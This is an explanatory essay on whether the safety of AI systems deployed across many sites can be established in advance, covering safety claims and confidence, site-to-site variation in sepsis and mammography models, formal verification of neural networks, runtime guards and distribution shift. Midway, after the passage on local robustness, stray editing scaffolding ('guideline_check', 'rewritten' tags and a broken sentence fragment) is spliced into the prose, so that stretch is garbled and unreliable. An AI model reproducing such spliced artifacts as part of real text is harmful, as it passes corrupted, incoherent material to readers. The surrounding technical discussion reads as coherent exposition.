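# Whether the Safety of a Widely Deployed AI System Can Be Established in Advance

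## What it would mean to establish safety in advance

Developers usually test an AI system in a few places and then deploy copies in many more. A company tests a medical prediction model on records from a handful of hospitals and sells it to hundreds. A self-driving company trains its system in one city and then opens in another, and a language model can go from its developer's test suite to all its customers on the same day. Establishing the safety of such a system in advance means having good grounds to believe, before anyone switches the copies on, that they will not do unacceptable harm where they are deployed. The subject draws on safety engineering, which developed around aircraft, cars and nuclear plants, and on the branch of medical statistics that studies whether predictions made for one group of patients hold for another. A *site* is a place or population where a copy runs, such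 as a hospital, a city or one customer's installation.

The first example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Epic Systems, a large maker of hospital records software, offers its customers the model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic released the second version in 2022 and reported results from three sites. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) checked it on 227,091 hospital visits at four large health systems. It separated septic patients from the rest about as well as Epic had reported, and rather better at two of the four systems. But the score at which an alert would catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at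 Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Epic's figures held up, but no hospital could have used figures of that kind to work out where to set its own alarm.

### The parts of a safety claim

To be checkable, a safety claim must specify the version of the system, what people use it for, the conditions they use it under, the harmful event in question, an upper limit on how often that event happens, and how much confidence the evidence gives in that limit. "The sepsis model is safe" can't yet be checked because it doesn't give these details. If even one is missing, two people can agree with the claim while disagreeing about the facts.

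Hospitals using version 2 of Epic's sepsis model may not be running the same model. The first version had the same fixed coefficients everywhere, while the second trains on local data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. All four health systems in the study had tuned their models beforehand, and Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on the untuned model.

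The conditions matter just as much. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet, and that exclusion removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. A claim about adult inpatients with a blood count on file therefore doesn't cover all adult inpatients.

The harmful event probably needs the most careful definition. When a sepsis alert system misses a case, treatment can be delayed. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, and frequent false alarms lead staff to ignore the alerts. A missed alert harms nobody if a doctor spots the sepsis anyway, so the rate of missed alerts does not measure the rate of harm.

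Self-driving cars raise the same problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their made-up log of 50,000 decisions, it intervenes needlessly twice and fails to intervene twice. They show that an assessor who knows only the number of failures, not their kind, can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious. Their log also shows how narrowly conditions can be defined: urban streets, daytime, dry road, an intersection with signals, a speed of 10 to 15 metres per second, software version 5.2. Failures at slightly higher speeds are counted in a separate category.

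An upper limit on the probability of failure turns a description of a system's safety into a promise. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes a certificate, issued before deployment, that the probability of failure over a defined domain does not exceed a stated value. The certificate does not cover inputs from outside that domain, so something has to detect them while the system is running.

A complete claim about the sepsis alarm might be that, with this hospital's tuned copy of version 2 set to page a nurse at scores of 20 and above, no more than 2 in every 1,000 adult inpatients with a blood count on file will suffer a dangerous delay in treatment. The claim would also state that the evidence supports this limit with 95% confidence. These numbers are invented.

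### Two meanings of confidence

The ceiling and the confidence are easy to confuse, since both can be probabilities. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun tomorrow and whose sunny forecasts have been right 95% of the time. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, not tomorrow's weather. A developer can trade the ceiling against the confidence, making either a very strong claim ("no cyber risk") that the evidence supports weakly or a more modest one (harm above a certain size has at most a certain probability) that it supports well.

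Assessors use the word "confidence" in two senses, which Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) compare in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose a system completes a test without failures, and an assessor reports 95% confidence that its failure rate is below some bound. In the frequentist sense, this means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would pass the same test at most 5% of the time. In the Bayesian sense, it means that there is a 95% probability that the system's failure rate is below the bound, given the test results and what the assessor believed beforehand.

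The two can differ widely on the same data. Suppose a tool runs 3,000 times without a harmful failure. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So the test gives 95% frequentist confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Now take an assessor who thinks, from experience, that tools like this come in two kinds: good ones that fail once in 10,000 uses and bad ones that fail once in 1,000. A good tool gets through 3,000 uses cleanly about 74% of the time. If the assessor started out believing that only a tenth of such tools are good, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of

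(0.1 × 0.74) / (0.1 × 0.74 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.62

that this one is. An assessor who began by thinking nine-tenths of them good ends up at 99%. Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic. The Bayesian figure answers the question most people actually have, but it needs a starting belief that somebody has to defend.

Both calculations also assume that the failure rate is constant. Zhao and colleagues explain that this means a finished version of the system working in unchanging conditions. A major update or a move to another country may change the rate, and the old test is then no longer sufficient evidence by itself.

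### Proof, bound and judgement

People who ask whether a system is safe may want different things. Some want proof that the harmful event cannot happen, which mathematicians can provide for some systems under some assumptions. Others would accept a statistical bound on how often the event happens. Others want a judgement that the risk remaining after all the safeguards are in place is acceptable.

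*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) treats safety as a matter of judgement. It rejects a clean division between safe and unsafe systems and says that no system is free of risk. It defines risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and tolerable risk as the level society will accept in a given setting. A system is safe once its risk falls below that level. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service, and the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than anyone would now. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) similarly defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do its job, within its defined scope, without unacceptable risk. Someone must still decide how much confidence is sufficient and how much risk is unacceptable.

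Deciding whether a system is safe enough takes both a bound on the harm it does and a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. If a tool is said to harm at most 2 patients in 1,000, someone has to decide whether that rate is acceptable, and they also need evidence that the real rate isn't 20 in 1,000. Much of the argument about AI safety seems to come from confusing the standards. A critic who says that nobody can guarantee the system and a developer who answers that it passed its tests may both be right, because they are applying different standards.

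### The average site, the next site and every site

A safety claim also needs a scope. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size use the same diagnostic tool, and everyone agrees to tolerate at most one harmful miss per 1,000 patients. The rates in this example are invented, and for simplicity they are true long-run rates with no sampling error.

| Hospital | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
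| Harmful misses per 1,000 patients | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Within the limit of 1? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The average across sites is 0.9, so the tool is safe on average, but it is not safe at every site, because Hospital J has more than three times the tolerable rate. If an eleventh hospital that has yet to switch the tool on resembles a random draw from the same pool, it has about one chance in ten of having a rate like J's. That risk is acceptable if the hospital wants 90% assurance, but not if it wants 95%.

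If the developer had tested at only three of the ten hospitals, picked at random, there would have been a 70% chance of missing J. In that case, the developer would have reported an average between 0.5 and 0.8. Testing more patients at those three hospitals would not have helped, because the problem did not occur there.

The average also depends on the hospitals being the same size. If J treated as many patients as the other nine combined, the average over patients would be about 2.0, twice the limit, even though the other nine would still be within it.

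The right scope depends on who is asking. A health ministry counting deaths across a country has some reason to care about the average, but a patient at J has none. Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor of computer science at Oregon State University, describes a similar split in Frueh (2025), *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, between machine-learning researchers, who have mostly looked at average-case accuracy, and people who build safety-critical systems, who worry about the worst case.

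### Validation, ranking and calibration

Distribution shift often sets a hospital like J apart. This is a difference between the cases that developers built or tested a system on and the cases it is used on. The patients may be older, or the scanner may come from another manufacturer. Medical statisticians classify tests of a model by how much of this difference they can detect. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definitions. Internal validation checks the model on the population it was developed from, for instance on records held back from training. External validation uses new patients, either from the same place at a later time or from somewhere else. Local validation checks the model at the site that is about to use it. Usage varies a little, and Wong and colleagues also use "internal validation" for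 a hospital's check on its own patients.

Most of these studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) explains it as the probability that a model ranks a positive case above a negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for its second sepsis model, and the four outside health systems measured 0.82 to 0.92.

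An AUROC is not a failure rate, though. When the alarm is set to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each health system, the model misses 40% at all of them, but the rate of false alarms varies. The alarm went off in about 17% of visits without sepsis at Michigan, which had the lowest AUROC, and about 4% at MetroHealth in Cleveland, which had the highest.

An AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between the risks a model predicts and the frequencies doctors then observe. If every predicted risk in a hospital were twice its correct value, the ranking of patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but decisions based on those risks would change. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a doctor who recommends a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. If the model overestimates risk, that doctor will recommend many unnecessary biopsies. They add that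 calibration usually worsens more than ranking does when a model is used in a new place or at a later time.

Their paper also gives a real example of the next-site question. Researchers had tested a model for predicting death among hospital patients with COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the result at a new site, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. A hospital that read only the average would have had little idea how well the model would perform there. They write that even good and similar results in tens of places do not completely guarantee a model's performance in the next one.

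### Starting from the acceptable risk

Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, emphasizes that safety engineers and machine-learning developers tend to work in opposite orders. Safety engineers first write down where the system will operate, divide that domain into scenarios, and ask what could go wrong in each, how likely it is and how bad it would be. They then set the acceptable level of risk. Design begins only after that, and at the end they check the system against the requirements.

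*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), a fuller version of the talk, uses the example of a heavy truck on a freeway. When a car cuts in from the left, the truck might hit it, be hit from behind or the side, or leave the road. The acceptable risk is one death per 10⁸ hours of driving, or more than 11,000 years of continuous driving. The engineer uses this limit to derive a minimum following distance, and then uses that distance to derive requirements for perception, braking, steering, brake lights and the controller's response time. Simulation and road tests come afterwards, with a numerical target already set.

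Developers usually start a machine-learning project by gathering as much data as they can, much of it collected by other people for other purposes. They then train a model and report its accuracy. According to Dietterich, nothing in this procedure ensures that the data cover the domain or that the model meets any safety requirement. Learning theory offers statistical guarantees, but only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If actual use concentrates on a region the data cover poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large.

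Epic's practice looks closer to this second pattern. According to Patel and colleagues, the company trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, lists their AUROCs in its documentation, and offers them to health systems. An AUROC of 0.85 may be very good, but without a stated limit on missed or late treatment, there is nothing to compare it with.

The two professions are also used to very different error rates. The National Academies committee put the best image-recognition accuracy on a standard benchmark at 97.0%, an error rate about thirty million times the one in a billion commonly required of safety-critical systems. The committee did not expect better models alone to close that gap. It wanted engineers to build systems that stay safe when the learned component is wrong, for example by adding radar for when the camera fails. Dietterich, who sat on that committee, thinks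 machine learning can fit into the safety engineer's order of work if developers deliberately collect data to cover each scenario, look for places where the trained model behaves badly, and collect more data there.

All of this assumes that someone can specify where the system will operate. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the committee, says in Frueh's article that safety engineers restrict the domain to get the performance they need, whereas machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere. Dietterich notes that general-purpose AI has no defined operating domain except in narrow applications. A safety claim about it is therefore incomplete until someone narrows its use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that is safe when it handles only text from internal sources and serves only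 authorised employees.

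## Whether a mathematical proof can give certainty

Engineers use formal verification when they want proof that a harmful event cannot happen. A program called a verifier either proves that a piece of software has a stated property for every input in a stated set, or finds an input for which the property fails. A proof can cover an infinite set of inputs, such as every number between −1 and 1, whereas a million tests would leave infinitely many of those numbers untried.

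### Proving something about a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation, so mathematicians can reason about it like any other. Suppose a toy network has one input, x, and two hidden nodes, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is their sum, and the safety rule is that it must stay below 1.5 for every input from −1 to 1.

The verifier first uses a shortcut. Neither node can exceed 1, so the output can't exceed 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the rule, because it doesn't account for the two nodes never being large at the same time. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, the second node gives 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first node gives 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so the rule holds.

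Each node of this kind is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. No computer can check them one by one. Practical verifiers use bounds like the first one to rule out huge numbers of patterns at once, and consider a node's on and off cases separately only where they have to.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, did this for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers were exploring whether 45 small networks, with 300 such nodes each, could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. For 42 of the networks, the team proved that "clear of conflict" never scores best in certain encounters with an aircraft straight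 ahead. They also found a fault in one network. After advice to turn weakly left, and with plenty of vertical separation, it was supposed to either repeat that advice or output "clear of conflict", but the verifier found an input that produced something else. On another rule, the verifier ran out of time. The slowest set of successful proofs, covering 41 networks, took more than four days of computing, and the verifier timed out on the other four networks.

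Proofs like these are attractive for a product with hundreds of copies, because a property proved for one copy holds for every other copy with the same weights, wherever it runs. Once sites retrain their copies, as hospitals do with Epic's sepsis model, the weights differ and each retrained copy would need its own proof.

### What verifiers can reach

The ACAS Xu rules were easy to write because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make up a pedestrian. Researchers who verify image classifiers therefore usually prove a more limited property called local robustness. A network is robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if changing each number in x by at most δ never changes the network's answer. Katz and colleagues tried this at five points on one ACAS Xu network. At one point they found a change within 0.05 that altered the advice,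 and proved that no change within 0.025 could do so. They could prove a version covering all inputs at once only for small networks.

text's source title, if any, and the title has none.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Verifiers have improved a lot since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest whose problems included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the rules for this classifier covered changes to a single pixel, and others covered changes to the whole image. The contest also included vision transformers, a type of network closer to today's large models, but its designers had cut these networks down to two or three layers, and the networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The permitted change was 1/255 of the brightness range,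 which is one step on the usual scale. An X-ray from another manufacturer's scanner may differ from every image in the test set by far more than that, in which case the proof doesn't apply to it.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool that came fourth in the competition, and one from the winner, which solved 3,164 problems. Rounding is part of the difficulty, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer that runs the network rounds at every step. A case very close to the limit can therefore pass or fail depending on the rounding. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

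### The case for proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that powerful AI should run only with a proof of safety. They reason that testers try the attacks they can think of, and a cleverer attacker, perhaps another AI, may think of more, but no amount of intelligence lets a system prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof also takes little computation, however hard the proof was to find, so people could accept one from an AI they don't trust. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that runs a program only with a proof that it meets the hardware's requirements. They expect that most such programs won't be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify easily. Instead, AI would discover the algorithms and write them as ordinary code.

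*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general version of this programme, which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification, given the world model. For Dietterich's truck on the freeway, the world model would cover how other cars brake and cut in, the specification might be the limit of one death per 10⁸ hours, and the verifier would have to show that the truck's controller stays within that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a sound upper limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee.

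Advocates of proof have a fairly strong case against relying on tests. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A car that has driven a million miles safely may stop being safe if other drivers get used to it and start driving more aggressively around it. Advocates also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. But bridge engineers have never shown that a bridge can't fall, and some still do, so this example supports theory more than proof.

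### Whether anyone can write the harm down

A verifier checks only the rule it is given, which may not be the rule anyone wanted. Katz and colleagues found an example in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with only five inputs and five outputs. One of their rules was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Of the 36 networks they checked, 35 broke this rule. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the rule itself was wrong.

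Tegmark and Omohundro's most convincing examples come from computer security, where it is easy to specify that nobody should get into a computer without valid credentials. Harm in medicine is much harder to specify, because a missed sepsis alert harms some patients and not others, and the specification would have to define which. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are difficult to formalise in general, and suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. That would help if one of the specifications were badly drafted, but not if all of them left out the same harm.

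A general-purpose language model often has no specification. Testers look for kinds of bad behaviour they already know about, but the model can't pass or fail without a standard for a particular use. The lack of a standard doesn't seem to make a model unsafe, though some critics conclude that it does by definition. A steel beam isn't weaker because it lacks a load rating. But a builder has no good grounds for putting a floor on an unrated beam, and a hospital that installs a chatbot without a standard is in much the same position.

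### Whether the world model holds at every site

Even if the harm has been specified correctly, the proof holds in a model of the world, which may not match the conditions where the system is used. A car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a, ignoring the delay before the brakes bite. At 15 metres per second on a dry road, with a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, that distance is about 16 metres. An engineer could therefore prove that a car that starts braking 20 metres from a stationary obstacle will always stop in time. On ice, where the deceleration might be 1.5 metres per second squared, the same car needs 75 metres, so it would hit the obstacle even though the theorem is still true in the model.

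Dalrymple and colleagues would deal with this by making the world model pessimistic, so that it covers everything that might plausibly happen. For the car, that means assuming ice everywhere and keeping a 75-metre gap, which would make it nearly useless in city traffic. The alternative is to prove safety only for dry roads and have something check that the road is dry. For a system that will run in hundreds of places, I expect developers to mostly choose the second approach, which requires evidence from each site that the assumptions hold there.

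The ACAS Xu proofs have a similar gap. They cover the advice that the networks give, but not whether aircraft that follow it actually miss each other. Katz and colleagues suggest that question as a next step. Answering it requires a model of how aircraft move, which is at least well understood. Tegmark and Omohundro also want DNA synthesis machines that won't run without a proof of safety, and that would require a model of what a new sequence does in a human body. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a critic of the programme, compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that the function of much human RNA is still unknown.

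### Whether the sensors report the truth

A proof about ACAS Xu starts from the distance and angle that the network receives. If the radar gives the wrong distance, the network can satisfy every rule and still steer the aircraft into a collision. The problem is harder for self-driving cars, because another neural network has to identify what is on the road from camera images.

Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a partial answer called a perception contract. Engineers work out how much perception error the controller can tolerate, then prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as errors remain within that limit. The proof therefore doesn't require perfect perception. But someone still has to show that the errors stay within the limit, and evidence from the streets of one city may not be enough to show this for another city.

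A self-driving car's controller could slow the car whenever its perception is unreliable, but only if it could detect things unlike anything in its training data, such as a new kind of scooter or an animal that doesn't live near the test site. The novelty detector also relies on learned features, and it misses a strange object if those features don't separate it from familiar ones. Nobody knows how to guarantee this separation. A proof of safety on open roads therefore holds only under certain assumptions, and its value depends on how few they are and how well people can check them.

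### Verifying a guard instead

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call the guaranteed-safe proposals speculative. They think it is not currently feasible to understand a learned model well enough to rule out faults in it. They would rather trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can verify. The model proposes an action, and a guard allows it or substitutes something safer.

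In the braking example, the guard could be a few lines of code that compare the gap ahead with v²/2a and apply the brakes when the gap gets too small. Engineers can prove that this code is correct without knowing anything about the network that drives the car. As long as the assumptions held, the car would stop in time even if the network were badly wrong.

The guard has to measure the gap and the car's speed, and estimate how much grip the road offers. It may also need to detect what is behind the car, since braking hard in front of a heavy truck can cause the crash it was meant to prevent. It should get this information independently of the model, because a guard that relies on the same faulty camera network will miss the same obstacle. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards for self-driving cars often need AI to perceive other vehicles. Their remedies include different kinds of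 sensor, very narrow operating conditions, and layers of guards that end in conventionally engineered ones. Another design requires the driving system to supply evidence for its decision, such as laser measurements showing a clear lane, so that the guard only has to check the evidence.

Guards work best where the dangerous quantity is easy to measure. A drug pump can have a verified limit on the dose because the pump can measure it. No simple guard can detect sepsis, which is why hospitals wanted a model. Similarly, a guard around a language model can block payments above a set amount or access to the wrong patient's file. But it would have to interpret the model's advice about a medicine to judge whether that advice is dangerous, and would probably need its own language model to do so.

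### What AI-written proofs change

The amount of work involved used to be a good reason to doubt that the use of proof would become common. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code, took roughly 20 person-years. *Prediction* (2025), an essay on formal methods, notes that they were still uncommon even among engineers working on medical devices and aircraft.

AI has since made proofs far easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents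 verified the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal down to individual machine instructions. Their proofs are more than three million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

Larger projects that require both code and proof are still difficult for AI agents. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 multi-part software projects with the specifications already written, and the best agent completed 27. People had reviewed every specification by hand, but several errors in the specifications and reference code were found only when the researchers let agents submit formal proofs that something was wrong.

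Writing the specification now looks harder than writing the code and proving it correct, which Tegmark and Omohundro thought were the hard steps in 2023. They wanted humans to stay in charge of the specification. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to turn 581 programming problems from plain English into formal specifications. The best model got 77.8% right, and models often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. In one of the paper's examples, a program should find the first place where a number appears in a sorted list. If the specification only requires the number to appear at the reported place, the verifier will certify a program that wrongly returns the third occurrence.

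*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) gives an example in which an AI rewrites an encryption library and the new code passes every test. However, the code's running time depends on the secret key, so an attacker could learn something about the key by measuring how long the code takes to run. A verifier would catch this fault, but only because someone had thought to include a timing requirement in the specification.

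AI therefore helps a great deal with proving and somewhat with specifying, but it has done much less for the world model. Most of these achievements concern ordinary code, whose designers could say what it should do, so they are more useful for guards and the software around an AI model than for the model itself. A small team may soon be able to write and verify the braking guard in an afternoon, but they would still have to find out how slippery the roads get in each city where the car will drive.

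## What changes from one site to the next

Copies of an AI system with identical weights can fail more often at one site than at another because the cases differ. The installed systems may differ too, since each site connects its own equipment, sets its own alert threshold and decides who answers the alerts.

Statisticians use probabilities to describe the differences between cases. Here x is what a system receives about a patient, such as an age, some blood results or a scan, and y is the outcome it predicts, such as whether the patient has a disease. P(x) describes how often each kind of patient appears at a site. P(y) is how common the outcome is there, and P(y|x) is how likely the outcome is for a patient with inputs x. A distribution shift changes at least one of these.

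### The mix of patients

Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, use the standard name *covariate shift* for a change in P(x) alone. The system still fails at the same rate on each type of patient, but the mix of patients changes. Suppose it fails for 1% of patients under 65 and 5% of older patients. At a test hospital where 80% of patients are under 65, its failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. At a hospital where only 30% are under 65, the rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.8%.

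If a developer publishes the failure rate for each age group, the second hospital can work out its own overall rate in advance. This works only if age is the difference that matters and the test included enough older patients to measure their rate.

Hospitals that seem similar can have quite different patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of women with ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. The average age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56, and ages differed even among specialist cancer centres within Italy. In intensive care, *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* found statistically significant differences in between 37% and 60% of 48 patient measurements when comparing any two of three datasets. Even small differences can be statistically significant in datasets that large, so those percentages are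 a poor guide to how much a model's errors would change.

A model's performance at a new site depends on how much the patients there vary, as well as on the average patient. Patients who are much alike are harder for any model to rank by risk. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for heart disease, whose median AUROC was 0.76 on the data used to build them and 0.64 on outside data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the outside figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from having more similar patients to rank. A lower AUROC at a new site therefore doesn't always mean that the model predicts any particular patient's risk less accurately.

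### How common the condition is

*Label shift* is a change in P(y), such as how common a disease is, while P(x|y) stays fixed, meaning that sick patients look the same at every site and so do healthy ones. A diagnostic tool then keeps its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it does not flag. But its alerts can become much less useful where the disease is rarer, because a larger share of them are false.

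Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and three hospitals each use it on 10,000 patients. These numbers are invented.

| Patients with the condition | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 200 |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% | 40 |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 20 |

Most alerts are correct at a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition, but six out of seven are false alarms where only 1% have it. The tool assesses each patient in the same way at both, but the
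second hospital has far fewer sick patients to flag and slightly more healthy ones to flag by mistake. Missed cases also fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to 2, so a safety claim that counted only missed cases would make the tool look ten times better at the hospital where its alerts are least useful.

Predicted risks also become inaccurate when a condition is more or less common at the new site. Suppose a scan result means a 50% risk at the hospital where 10% of patients have the condition. The odds of having it are 1 to 9 before the scan and 1 to 1 after it, so the result multiplies the odds by 9. Where only 1% of patients have the condition, the same result raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 9 to 99, a risk of about 8%. A tool that still reports 50% overstates the risk sixfold. A change in P(y) therefore changes P(y|x), even if the disease looks the same at both hospitals.

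Differences of this size are realistic. In the ovarian study, 26% of patients at the cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Sensitivity may also change from site to site. Butler and colleagues note that hospital patients are usually more ill than family doctors' patients, who tend to be at an earlier stage of disease. Early disease is often harder to detect, so a tool that moves from hospitals to family doctors could miss a larger share of the sick as well as produce more false alarms per correct alert.

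### What the same inputs mean

Statisticians call it *concept shift* when P(y|x) changes while the mix of patients stays the same, so that patients with identical inputs face different risks at different sites. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists two causes: hospitals treat patients differently, and they differ in how common unrecorded factors are, such as particular genetic changes in a tumour. Suppose two hospitals admit patients with the same ages and blood results, but one starts treatment within an hour and the other takes six. A model trained on the faster hospital's data will probably underestimate the risk at the slower one.

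A hospital can compare its input distribution, P(x), with the test site's before it switches a tool on. To check for concept shift, it also has to find out what happened to its patients.

Doctors may also define or judge the outcome differently. Van Calster and colleagues describe a review of 27 studies of delirium models. The studies assessed delirium in at least ten different ways and, as a result, reported very different rates of it. In another study, seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in the same 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. The inputs can be just as subjective. Clinicians who examined women with ovarian tumours recorded anywhere from about 0 to 20% of their patients as using hormonal therapy, partly because the clinicians disagreed about what counted.

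Judgements of this kind may help explain a result in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). The model classifies the edges of a breast mass and uses that classification to predict cancer. Its one-versus-rest AUROC for classifying edges was 0.95 at Duke University, where a single radiologist had labelled the training images, but 0.63 and 0.70 on two outside datasets. The team attributes the drop to distribution shift and the small size of the datasets. The model still based its answers on the right part of each image, so a doctor would not have detected the drop by checking that.

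Butler and colleagues think that hospitals usually face several shifts at once, and that the right remedy depends on the cause. In their fictional example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and investigators reweight the data to correct for a different mix of patients. This doesn't help because the two hospitals' monitors give different readings for the same patient, so the investigators need to recalibrate the measurements instead.

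### The system as installed

The X-ray machine can greatly affect how well an AI product reads mammograms. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial AI product on 22,673 mammograms from six Swiss screening sites, which used three models of X-ray machine. The product scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. With the alert threshold at 23 for every machine, it flagged 23.5% of the mammograms from Siemens machines and 5.0% of those from Philips machines. It caught 90.5% of the cancers in the Siemens mammograms and 65.7% of those in the Philips mammograms.

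Radiologists had caught 94.3% of the cancers on the Philips machines, so the images were probably good enough. An executive at the company that makes the product said its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Setting a separate threshold for each machine raised the share of cancers caught on the Philips machines to 77.1%, which was still poor. These percentages are rough because only 35 cancers came from those machines. The evidence is much stronger that Philips mammograms scored lower, by about ten points on average after the team adjusted for age, breast density and medical history.

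Machines of the same model can differ as well. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland et al., 2026) reports the settings of 498 British mammography machines. The machines were of seven models, each with between two and seven versions of its control software in use. The five screening units with Fujifilm machines each processed their images differently. The audit didn't test any AI on these settings, but it cites an earlier study in which a software upgrade changed the sharpness of the images so slightly that people could hardly see it. After the upgrade, the AI began recalling about four times as many women for further tests. Resetting its threshold brought the recall rate back to normal.

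A threshold that worked once may need resetting even when the model ranks cases as well as before. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI alongside normal screening at 12 London sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set the threshold using images from 2016. By 2023, the AI was marking 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers marked 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images. The team raised the threshold after about two weeks, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

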